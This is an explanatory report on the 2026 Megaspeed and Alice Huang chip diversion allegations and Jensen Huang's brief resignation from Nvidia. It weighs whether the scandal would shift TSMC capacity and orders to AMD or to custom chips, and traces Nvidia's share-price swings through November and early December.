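# How the Alice Huang chip diversion scandal affected Nvidia, AMD and the AI chip market

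## The allegations, the resignation and how AI chips are ordered

The Alice Huang chip diversion scandal concerns whether Alice Huang, a businesswoman, and a Singapore company she once controlled helped move restricted AI chips into China. The company was a customer of Nvidia, the American chip designer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his relationship with her. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. After the resignation, commentators argued that Nvidia would lose orders to its rival AMD.

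The commentators start with an allegation about smuggling and end with a forecast about purchase orders and factory space, but nobody has established much of what connects the two. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of the accusation and of how customers buy AI chips.

### The companies and the people

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but the hardware also suits the arithmetic inside neural networks, and Nvidia's GPUs now train and run many of the world's AI models. Chips built for this work are called AI accelerators. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), also based in Santa Clara, sells GPUs as accelerators too and is the obvious second choice for buyers who want them ready-made. But Google, Amazon and some other large buyers also use custom chips, which are accelerators designed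 for one buyer's own use, so an order that Nvidia loses does not necessarily go to AMD.

Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chip diversion means delivering one of these chips without the licence required for that destination or user.

Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the scandal, buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. The Associated Press reported in *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026) that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a video-game developer from Shenzhen. In March 2023 it took the name Megaspeed International, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies global security,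 found that she became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder that month. She had previously worked in finance, at CITIC Securities, HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong and Hexi, a Shanghai investment firm.

How long Alice Huang stayed at Megaspeed is disputed. By November 2023 the public records no longer listed her as a director, and her shares had gone to a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong. But in May 2026 Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee who said that she was "actually still our boss". Culper is a short seller, an investor who profits if a share falls, so it had a reason to publish the most damaging version. Megaspeed has since said, in a statement that AsiaOne carried in *S'pore firm Megaspeed, tied to Jensen Huang's alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026), that she officially left on 30 August 2025. That date, 21 months after she had dropped off the list of directors, fits the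 employee's account better than it fits a clean break in 2023.

### The alleged diversion

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) distinguishes between two ways Megaspeed's Chinese customers could have used its chips.

Remote access means renting computing power on chips that stay in a data centre outside China. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies this way. The practice was generally legal so long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, although a US rule of 19 November 2026 has since narrowed what is allowed. Megaspeed may not have met even the older condition in spirit. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees there and heard that most of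 the directors were in China. These details bear on who was really behind the company, but they do not show that any chips were moved into China.

The other is smuggling, for which Grunewald considers the evidence thinner. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one".

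At the average price implied by those totals, roughly $34,000 a chip, the 50,000 chips were worth about $1.7 billion. That count covers only the chips Nvidia failed to find on its first check, and chips missing from one warehouse may be in another. The later assurance is also open to doubt because Nvidia was checking on its own customer, and some outside accounts conflict with it. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

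The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* gives a larger figure. It reports that the rapport between the two Huangs, which it dates to at least 2023, facilitated the shipment of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. According to Grunewald, this claim is based on two people who know Alice Huang and said she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies. Those companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

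The overlap between the $7.5 billion and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion is unknown, so the combined total could be anywhere from $7.5 billion, if the larger figure already includes every Megaspeed chip, to $12.1 billion, if it includes none. The $4.6 billion is what Megaspeed imported, much of which it may have used lawfully in Malaysia or elsewhere in the region, while the $7.5 billion is an estimate of trade into China. No published report supports adding the two figures or treating either one as the value of what Megaspeed smuggled.

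Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In late 2025 it said there was no evidence of any illicit transfer of chips. In November 2026 it described its business as "legitimate and lawful" and said it had hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation. Singapore's government said in late October 2026 that its authorities were investigating Megaspeed but not Alice Huang.

### From the first reports to the reinstatement

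The New York Times had written about Megaspeed and suspected smuggling in the autumn of 2025, and Jensen Huang had stayed in his post. The reports in the autumn of 2026 also alleged that he had a relationship with Alice Huang and that she worked for Chinese intelligence.

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials suspected some of Megaspeed's chips had ended up in China. By the end of that month press reports also included the accusation that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence source, and on 6 November The New York Times reported that the US government suspected her of spying. According to the Associated Press's summary of that report, top policymakers had received a memo citing intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to influence Nvidia so that its most advanced chips would be easier to get in China. China's foreign ministry called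 the allegation unsubstantiated and "nothing but smears against China".

*Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang told staff he was "deeply sorry" for having been unfaithful to his wife. On 8 November the board opened an independent investigation. Nvidia said the board had confidence in Jensen Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the inquiry.

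Bloomberg reported on 9 November that after Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was going on. The Justice Department later took over the investigation. Congressional investigators later asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and chose what to include, and Teter was describing a doubt rather than something he knew.

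On Wednesday 11 November The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The board met the same day to consider removing him, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter quoted in the news agency story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). On 12 November Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened.

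The order of events suggests that the chip diversion allegations were only part of the reason Jensen Huang resigned. The board declared its confidence in him on 8 November, when the spying allegation was already public and Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed's imports were more than ten months old. It met to consider his removal only on the day the report about a subordinate appeared. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. Many accounts roughly attribute his fall to the allegations, and the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) gives the security worry as the cause in its headline. But the resignation is weak evidence about the smuggling claims, and reading it as an admission that Nvidia sold chips into China goes too far.

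Investors worried instead about whether Nvidia could carry out its plans. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, said that the company's plans for new products were largely visible for several years ahead, and that the danger was in carrying them out without the man who had run "an extraordinarily complex system". Jones, speaking for the board, said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

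The board did not at first intend to bring Jensen Huang back, as Holt (2026) recalled in *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately*. On 23 November, it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candour, and that input from senior levels of the US government had made the board confident that he posed no national security risk. President Donald Trump, who had argued for his return, called the decision "correct and proper", Xinhua reported in *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Kress returned to serving only as chief financial officer. The investigation continues, and the board has added a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security.

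Some forecasts about AMD relied on buyers leaving an Nvidia without Jensen Huang, which could only have happened in the eleven days up to 23 November. Forecasts that investigations and stricter export enforcement would cost Nvidia sales still applied after that date, and news over the following two weeks gave them more support.

### The December evidence

On 1 December Jensen Huang answered questions from members of Congress under oath and behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman from New York, said afterwards that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". Deutscher (2026), in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*, notes that Jensen Huang had reportedly told Congress in March 2025 that there was no evidence of this. His position has changed, but less than this may suggest. In his opening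 statement the same day he said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." The two views are compatible, since prosecutors have brought smuggling cases unrelated to Megaspeed. He also said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information.

The same day, the New York Times reported that Nvidia had sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after putting it on an internal "block list". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), also from that day, lists things he could not recall or did not know, including how many AI chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what checks it made on the company and why it stopped selling to it. Because Nvidia had already stopped those sales, they would not count in an estimate of the business it lost to the scandal.

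The most concrete evidence of chips inside China came out on 2 December in a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). The reporters went through hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank in which companies pledged servers as collateral for loans. The filings don't mention Nvidia, but they list serial numbers, which the reporters matched with records on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro of California and Gigabyte of Taiwan. They found nearly 400 servers at three companies tied to Alice Huang or her family, in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Kang Wei, who appears to be her husband, chaired one of the three until 2024.

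Most of the servers held Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Of the two, only the H200 can legally be sold to China, and Trump allowed that only in December 2025, after many of the filings were made. Another 28 servers held Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the US does not authorise for China.

This find is much better evidence than a gap in an audit because it places specific machines at specific companies. It is also much smaller. Servers of this kind commonly hold eight GPUs, which would make the total a little over 3,000 chips, compared with the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported and the 240,000 in the larger allegation. It does not show that these machines passed through Megaspeed, or that Nvidia knew where they were going. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies, and Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia complied with export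 controls and did not sell restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. On 30 November, Nvidia had said it would begin requiring overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are.

### How an order for AI chips travels

The way the industry sells its products explains how a Californian server could reach Inner Mongolia without its maker having dealt with anyone there. It also explains why "Nvidia will lose orders" can mean two different things.

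A cloud company that wants 10,000 accelerators usually agrees with Nvidia on the model, quantity and delivery date, then orders complete machines from a server maker such as Super Micro, Gigabyte or Dell. A smaller buyer may go through a distributor instead and never speak to Nvidia. The server maker buys the accelerators from Nvidia, mounts them in servers with processors, networking and cooling, and ships the servers to a data centre, sometimes through several middlemen. Each resale adds a step between Nvidia and the user, and the servers can be diverted along the way. Nvidia has normally sold the accelerators by then, whether the servers end up in Malaysia or Shanghai.

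Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The processors for both Nvidia's and AMD's leading accelerators are printed on silicon wafers by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or company that makes chips for others. Memory comes from other firms, such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single accelerator, a step that has often held up the whole industry. Production takes months, so Nvidia has to reserve capacity and buy materials well before it knows exactly who will buy every chip.

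There are therefore two sets of orders: customer orders, which buyers of chips or servers place with Nvidia or AMD, and supplier orders, which Nvidia or AMD places with the companies that make and package its chips. A drop in customer orders does not automatically reduce supplier orders, but accounts of the scandal tend to call both "orders" and treat them as interchangeable.

Suppose the cloud company cancels its order for 10,000 accelerators because of the headlines. Nvidia loses that customer order, but if other buyers are waiting, it sells them the same chips and leaves its supplier orders unchanged. It would have reason to cut its orders at TSMC only if cancellations exceeded the demand from waiting buyers, and even then work already under way would limit how much it could save. Nvidia may also reduce a supplier order for an old chip because a new one is replacing it, even if no customer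 has cancelled.

If AMD wins over the cloud company, it gains a customer order, but it can fill that order only if it has its own wafers, memory and packaging. Spare capacity at TSMC helps AMD only if buyers want more of its chips than it can already make. AMD needs both the demand and the capacity to meet it, and a fall in Nvidia's customer orders doesn't by itself provide either.

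## The claim that Nvidia would cut orders at TSMC and free capacity for AMD

On 11 November 2026, the day before Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, the Russian technology site 3DNews reported that people at supply-chain companies thought Nvidia might reduce its orders at TSMC and at ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips. The freed capacity could go to AMD and to four companies that help large buyers design custom chips: Broadcom, MediaTek, Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC).

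The claim is a prediction about Nvidia's orders at TSMC. 3DNews did not report that customers were leaving Nvidia, and Nvidia could order fewer wafers without losing customers, for instance if a new chief executive preferred to hold less inventory. The capacity would reach AMD only if Nvidia ordered less, the freed capacity suited AMD's chips, and AMD secured it ahead of other buyers.

### How chip designers reserve capacity

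A designer chooses one of TSMC's manufacturing processes, such as N3 (3-nanometre) or N2 (2-nanometre), and designs the chip to fit it. It then tells TSMC how many wafers it expects to need, and TSMC sets aside part of its production lines. The designer makes similar arrangements for memory and packaging. The research institute Epoch AI estimates each designer's use of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor) and CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging method. A shortage of any of these limits the number of finished accelerators.

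EconoTimes' *NVIDIA CEO Exit Puts Asian Chip Supplier Capacity in Focus* (2026) reports, citing Nvidia's annual filing, that the company may secure capacity while it is growing by committing to buy components in advance, sometimes with no right to cancel, or by paying deposits and premiums. A new chief executive would save little by cancelling purchases that Nvidia must pay for anyway, so a more cautious one would mostly place fewer new orders.

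The existing orders run well into 2027. Chang Chien-yi, president of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, told Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) that the island's exporters already had many of their orders for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026). Armina Rosenberg, a portfolio manager at Minotaur Capital whose fund owns Nvidia shares, said in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia's Asian supply chain prepares for life after Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had finished designing everything it would deliver over the next one to two years and was already making it. Chips that ship in late 2028 can't already be in production, because no wafer spends two years in a factory, but Nvidia does settle its designs that far ahead.

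Whether AMD could use a slot that Nvidia gave up depends first on the manufacturing process. A TSMC line can switch from one customer's chip to another's if both use the same process and the second customer's photomasks, the templates that put a circuit pattern on the wafer, are ready. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes Nvidia's move from its Blackwell chips, on the 4NP process, to its newer Rubin chips, on N3P, a version of N3. Google's and Amazon's custom chips are also on N3, so both companies could take over wafers that Nvidia had reserved for Rubin.

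AMD's position is more mixed because it builds accelerators from several small pieces of silicon that can come from different processes, and N3 wafers would help only with the pieces designed for N3. They would not help with its next server processors, Venice and Verano, which use the N2 and N2P processes, according to *輝達換將現利空？*, a report from 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese broadcaster's news site, on the suppliers likely to benefit from AMD's growth. If Nvidia instead cut orders for the older Blackwell wafers, AMD would have even less use for the freed capacity.

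Packaging capacity may have moved between these rivals before, but from AMD to Nvidia. In January 2025, AMD and Broadcom were reportedly giving up capacity they had booked for CoWoS-S, which joins chips on one large slab of silicon, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025). Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* covers a note in which the investment bank said it thought Nvidia could have this capacity converted to CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges, and make more of its own accelerators. So packaging capacity can change hands, but the new user may have to wait while the packager converts it.

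The same episode shows that rumours of order cuts can mislead when they cover only one type of packaging. Analysts at the bank Nomura wrote at the time that Nvidia could cut its CoWoS-S orders by up to 80% in 2025. Those orders were for Hopper, an ageing generation of chips, and Nvidia was moving to CoWoS-L for Blackwell. Sources inside TSMC told the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that the existing Blackwell orders stood. In the fiscal year that began later that month, Nvidia's data centre revenue reached $193.7 billion.

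A cut in Nvidia's orders could not have raised AMD's output in 2026, because extra chips would have taken months to make. A wafer on a leading process typically spends three or four months in the factory. Packaging and testing add some weeks, and then a server maker has to build the machines. If TSMC had given AMD one of Nvidia's slots on 12 November, the first accelerators from it would probably have reached a data centre in about May or June 2027, and only if AMD already had the necessary memory and packaging.

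### A shortage before the scandal

The supply chain was short of capacity for most of 2026. In June Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that supply remained tight even though Nvidia had secured "enormous volume" with its partners (Herald Business, 2026). A chief executive has an interest in saying that demand exceeds supply, but other companies' actions were consistent with his claim. *Chip supply chains shift* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that AMD, Google, Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD were turning to Samsung because TSMC had no free space on its advanced lines. *TSMC capacity crunch pushes Google, Nvidia closer to Intel* (Li, 2026) reported that Google and Nvidia were exploring Intel as a backup for manufacturing and packaging.

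A month later, Nvidia and other AI chip companies still faced shortages. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described the excess demand spreading to other foundries, packaging and testing firms, and factories overseas. In late October, days before the first reports about Alice Huang, AMD and Nvidia were each investing to expand their suppliers' capacity. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) listed the priorities as packaging, testing and substrates, the boards that finished chips sit on.

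Other chip designers would surely have wanted any capacity Nvidia gave up during the shortage, which supports part of the 3DNews prediction. But the shortage also makes it less believable that Nvidia would have cut its orders. In June it had been asking Intel for help because TSMC could not make enough, and any capacity it released would have gone to its competitors. A company in that position would normally sell the chips to the next customer in the queue.

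### Whether a successor would have ordered less

The best argument that Nvidia would cut its orders was that their huge size depended on Jensen Huang personally. Before Nvidia announced the resignation, an anonymous executive at a Taiwanese supplier told Reuters that "the new CEO may not be as aggressive as Jensen" in tying up manufacturing capacity. The executive feared that this could slow the supplier's expansion.

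Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, explained why suppliers might see it that way. He said Jensen Huang takes technologies that his engineers think are possible and turns them into products that the whole company commits money to. Suppliers can therefore see orders coming well in advance and are willing to keep up with demanding new specifications, and competitors then have to follow. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research expected Nvidia to make fewer aggressive investments in other companies and fewer big infrastructure deals without Huang.

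Nvidia had large investment plans that a new chief executive could reconsider. In May Jensen Huang had said that the company planned to invest about $150 billion a year in Taiwan. In South Korea, Nvidia and SK Group, the parent of the memory maker SK Hynix, were pursuing an AI plan worth about $500 billion. An official at a South Korean chip company told Reuters that its biggest question was whether a new chief executive would maintain "the same favourable relationship".

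None of these people forecast that Nvidia would cancel wafers it had already ordered. The Taiwanese executive was worried about growth, and Shah was talking about investments and deals. If Nvidia commits to less in future, its suppliers will build fewer new lines, which frees no capacity for AMD. Kuo credits Nvidia's commitments with driving investment across the whole AI industry, so on his account AMD might even end up worse off. The slowdown the supplier fears would help AMD only if the supplier built the new capacity anyway and sold it to another customer.

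In any case, no successor took over. The board hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find one and considered Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, according to *辞任11天后 黄仁勋恢复英伟达总裁、CEO及董事职务* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 23 November Haas said he would stay at Arm until 2033, and Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's return later that day. Colette Kress could have delayed a decision or two in her eleven days in charge, but as interim chief executive she had little reason to dismantle Nvidia's supply plans for 2027, and no account suggests that she tried.

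### What suppliers and investors expected

Most people who commented on Taiwan's suppliers expected little damage. Before the resignation, CNA spoke to three people in the chip industry. One, who worked in packaging and testing, thought Taiwan's supply chain could suffer over the next six months if American scrutiny increased, but expected AI to keep growing in the longer run. The other two expected demand to continue because cloud companies were still spending on data centres, businesses needed more computing power and Nvidia had long-standing relationships with its suppliers.

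After the resignation, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, told CNA that he expected little effect on TSMC or other suppliers because Nvidia's range of products and wider business would keep it strong. 三立新聞網's *AI供應鏈肉粽頭 黃仁勳下台後15檔訂單變化* reported that Taiwanese analysts also saw limited effects on TSMC.

These forecasts are weaker evidence against 3DNews's claim than they seem. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If Nvidia gave up some wafers during a shortage, TSMC would sell them to another customer at much the same price, so TSMC could be fine even if Nvidia had made the cut 3DNews described. Fedasiuk's reasoning that Nvidia itself would stay strong is more relevant to that claim than his conclusion about TSMC.

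Share prices have the same problem. On Monday 9 November, after the spying allegation but before the resignation, shares of Nvidia's main Taiwanese manufacturing partners rose. In *Nvidia's Taiwan partners rally despite Jensen probe*, Chen (2026) took this as a sign that investors did not yet expect serious disruption. On 12 November, while the board was deciding Jensen Huang's future, TSMC fell 2% and SK Hynix 1.6%, while Samsung rose 0.8%. These moves were small and may have had causes other than fear of lower Nvidia orders.

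Companies that assemble Nvidia's servers are a better test, because they cannot replace its business so easily. 唐's *黃仁勳辭職誰最傷？* reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia accounted for as much as 65% of the server maker Gigabyte's revenue in 2026, and for more than half at Quanta, another server maker, and at the chip tester King Yuan Electronics. 三立新聞網's *AI霸總辭職影響AI信心 含輝量26檔承壓* put Quanta's and Gigabyte's dependence on Nvidia at up to 70%. Investors did become more nervous about these companies. The same article linked a 263-point fall in Taiwan's main share index on 16 November to uncertainty about Nvidia's future orders under new management. But a one-day fall in the index does not show that Nvidia cancelled orders, and it came a week before Jensen Huang returned.

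Some Taiwanese analysts thought any danger would come much later. 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳去職NeoCloud採購生變？* reported that orders up to the first half of 2027 were settled, and that the doubts concerned the period after 2028. By then Nvidia would be moving to a new generation of server racks, and it was less clear how much the neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power, would be buying. In 三立新聞網's *輝達黃仁勳請辭資金流向這3檔 台積影響曝*, industry analysts saw delay as the main risk to suppliers. Nvidia might take longer to decide on new designs, and customers might take longer to approve them, so suppliers would make their profits later than planned. Such delays could leave gaps on a production line, but AMD and everyone else would have time to plan for them, unlike a sudden release of capacity in the winter of 2026.

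### The predicted gains for custom chips

Four of the five companies that 3DNews expected to benefit work on custom chips, and some of them would use the capacity to make chips for their customers. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Alchip is one of the outside firms that help Amazon with its Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI counts the wafers, memory and packaging in these chips as Google's and Amazon's, because those two companies design the chips and use them in their own data centres. If Broadcom got some of Nvidia's TSMC capacity for TPUs, Google would gain more computing power.

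This weakens the idea that AMD was the natural beneficiary. AMD would have had to compete for the slots with Google and Amazon, which have ample money, their own data centres to fill and chips on the same N3 process as Rubin. The Taiwanese analysts' lists of shares to buy after the resignation reflect this. They repeatedly include MediaTek, Alchip and GUC, and 唐 adds the server maker AIC. The analysts cite cloud companies' work on their own chips rather than any capacity that Nvidia had released.

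Large buyers had started developing their own chips long before the Alice Huang scandal. In June 2026, *MediaTek-Global Unichip tie-up talk puts TSMC's AI ASIC ecosystem on watch* (Chen, 2026) reported that cloud companies were speeding up this work, which increased demand for firms that could help with chip design. The same month, *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance* (Chen, 2026) gave a DigiTimes analyst's view that custom chips could challenge Nvidia's dominance as early as 2027. Designing a custom accelerator usually takes a couple of years, so a buyer that lost confidence in Nvidia in November 2026 could not have had a new chip of its own until about 2028. If custom chips do well in 2027, it will be because of decisions made before the scandal.

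### Whether Nvidia made the cut

There is no record of Nvidia cutting its orders at TSMC. Reuters asked TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung for comment on 12 November and got no immediate response. TSMC reported revenue of $46.72 billion for the three months to the end of September, up 41.2% in US dollars from a year earlier, but that quarter ended a month before the reports about Alice Huang, so it cannot show a cut made in response to them. Taiwanese companies publish each month's sales by the tenth of the following month, so the November figures for TSMC and ASE, the first to cover the resignation, were not due until 10 December. Those figures will be of little use for judging new orders, because wafers that TSMC delivered in November had entered the factory in the summer, and the total need not change if another customer takes Nvidia's place.

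DIGITIMES's December commentary *評析：NVIDIA風波後 AI供應鏈看後市「三大變化」* (2026) comes closest to supporting the prediction. Suppliers had gone from optimism to caution because Congress was investigating Nvidia and the US had tightened export controls. They still saw no change in AI demand, but they thought that shipments might slow for a while and that Nvidia's shipping difficulties were drawing attention to the progress of custom chips.

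The mood did change, but only after Jensen Huang's return, so a timid successor cannot be the cause. However, a delayed shipment affects servers that Nvidia's suppliers have mostly built already, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia should be able to find buyers for them in other regions. The suppliers thought demand had not changed, which suggests that blocked sales had not exceeded the demand from waiting buyers by early December.

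The prediction may yet appear to come true, but for reasons that predate the scandal. In August 2026, more than two months before it, Morgan Stanley already expected AMD's share of TSMC's advanced packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). The bank cited growing demand for AMD's processors from AI agents and TSMC's added capacity. AMD had also arranged for more packaging outside TSMC. In May it was working with ASE and its subsidiary SPIL on one packaging technology and with another Taiwanese firm, PTI, on a second, according to *Ahead of Computex* (Chizhik, 2026).

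Nvidia's share can fall in this way without Nvidia cutting its orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TSMC packages 100 units this year, 60 of them for Nvidia, and 150 next year, 84 of them for Nvidia. Nvidia's share drops from 60% to 56%, yet it gets 40% more packaging than before. A smaller share for Nvidia in 2027, or a larger one for AMD, would be roughly what Morgan Stanley expected without any scandal. Evidence of a cut would have to show that Nvidia took fewer wafers or less packaging than it had planned, and that it did so for some reason other than a change from one generation of chips to the next.

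## Nvidia's share price from late October to early December 2026

Nvidia's shares closed at about $187 on 6 November, the day The New York Times reported that the US government suspected Alice Huang of spying. Two weeks later they closed at $125.53, about a third lower, even though Nvidia had since reported sales above analysts' forecasts. On 23 November, when the board reinstated Jensen Huang, the shares rose 31%. No known change in Nvidia's orders was nearly as large, so the fall in the share price is a poor measure of lost business.

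The table lists the main days. The market-adjusted return is Nvidia's percentage move minus that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and roughly measures how much of the move was specific to Nvidia. Most of the daily moves come from market reports such as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Prices marked "about" are calculated from a known close and a percentage move, and a dash marks a missing figure.

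| Date | Close | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Market-adjusted return (points) | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | about $198–206 | — | — | — | Day after the report that Megaspeed's chips may have reached China |
| 6 November | about $187 | — | — | — | Report that the US suspects Alice Huang of spying |
| 9 November | $178.67 | −4.27% | — | — | First trading day after the board opens its investigation |
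| 10 November | about $169 | about −5.5% | — | — | Directors hire Joon Kim to lead the inquiry |
| 11 November | about $174 | about +3% | about +3.3% over 9–11 November | about −10.2 over 9–11 November | Report of a relationship with a subordinate; board meets |
| 12 November | $166.19 | −4.34% | −0.35% | −4.0 | Jensen Huang's resignation |
| 13 November | $162.85 | −2.01% | −0.40% | −1.6 | HSBC downgrades the shares |
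| 17 November | about $155 | −0.44% | −1.03% | +0.6 | Quarterly results, after the close |
| 18 November | — | lower | −0.23% | — | First trading day after the results |
| 20 November | $125.53 | −14.01% | −3.70% | −10.3 | Report of an accounting inquiry; AI shares plunge |
| 23 November | about $165 | +31.48% | +4.73% | +26.8 | Reinstatement |
| 24 November | about $155 | −5.86% | −0.50% | −5.4 | Technology shares retreat |
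| 1 December | — | +2.7% | +0.81% | +1.9 | Jensen Huang testifies to Congress |
| 2 December | — | over −3% | −0.04% | about −3 | Lawmakers unconvinced; servers traced to China |
| 3 December | — | — | +0.06% | — | Senators question Jensen Huang |
| 4 December | — | −7.81% | −1.47% | −6.3 | Report that Nvidia will file its accounts late |

### The figures in circulation

News reports differed widely on the size of the fall, mostly because they measured it at different times. On 12 November the shares fell as much as 14% at the open and closed down 4.34%. Most of the recovery took less than two hours. The shares were down 7.6% at 10:29 in New York, an hour after trading began, and 4.12% at 11:08, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Narrow Loss to 4.12% in 11:08 a.m. ET Snapshot* (2026).

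The dollar figures also differ because they were measured at different times. International Business Times' *5 Companies Most Affected by Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) put the loss in market value at roughly $400 billion over 9 and 10 November. AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026), written in the opening minutes of trading on 12 November, put it at about $800 billion for the week. The shares had recovered much of that loss by lunchtime. Multiplying the closing price that day by the 24.1 billion shares listed in Google Finance's *NVIDIA Corp (NVDA) Stock Price & News* shows that Nvidia was worth about $490 billion less than on 6 November.

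Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% over the five sessions to 13 November, a loss of about $570 billion in market value, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 2.5% over the same period.

The most misleading number is the fall of "more than 29%" since the end of October, which EconoTimes took from Bloomberg for *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). The article appeared late in the morning of 20 November, when the shares were down 3.7% on the day, but they closed down 14%. By the close, the shares had fallen between 37% and 39% since the end of October, and Nvidia had lost $1.7 trillion to $1.9 trillion in market value, not the $1.4 trillion in the article.

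The figures are ranges because it is unclear whether Bloomberg's 29% included that morning's drop. The shares closed on 30 October at about $198 if it did and about $206 if it did not.

### The falls outside the week of the resignation

Another common figure is a 24% fall in November before the results came out on the evening of the 17th. The shares fell 12.75% in the week to 13 November and about 13% in the rest of that period. A 24% fall leaves 0.76 of the price and a 12.75% fall leaves 0.8725, and 0.76 divided by 0.8725 is about 0.87. Subtracting 12.75 from 24 gives 11.25%, which is too low because each percentage fall applies to the price left by the previous one.

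Part of this came just afterwards. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that by the close on 17 November the shares had fallen 17% since the start of the previous week. That implies a price of about $155, 5% below the price on 13 November. The other 8% or so must have come in the first week of November, before the board opened its investigation and Jensen Huang admitted the affair to his staff.

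Nvidia's shares fell unevenly that week. They rose more than 2% on 3 November, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (2026) mentioned severe swings in chip shares over the preceding days. Nvidia therefore lost about 10% over the other four sessions. The whole market was weak, and the S&P 500 lost around 2.5% between 3 and 6 November, but Nvidia fell much further. The first reports about Alice Huang had already appeared by then and probably explain some of the difference.

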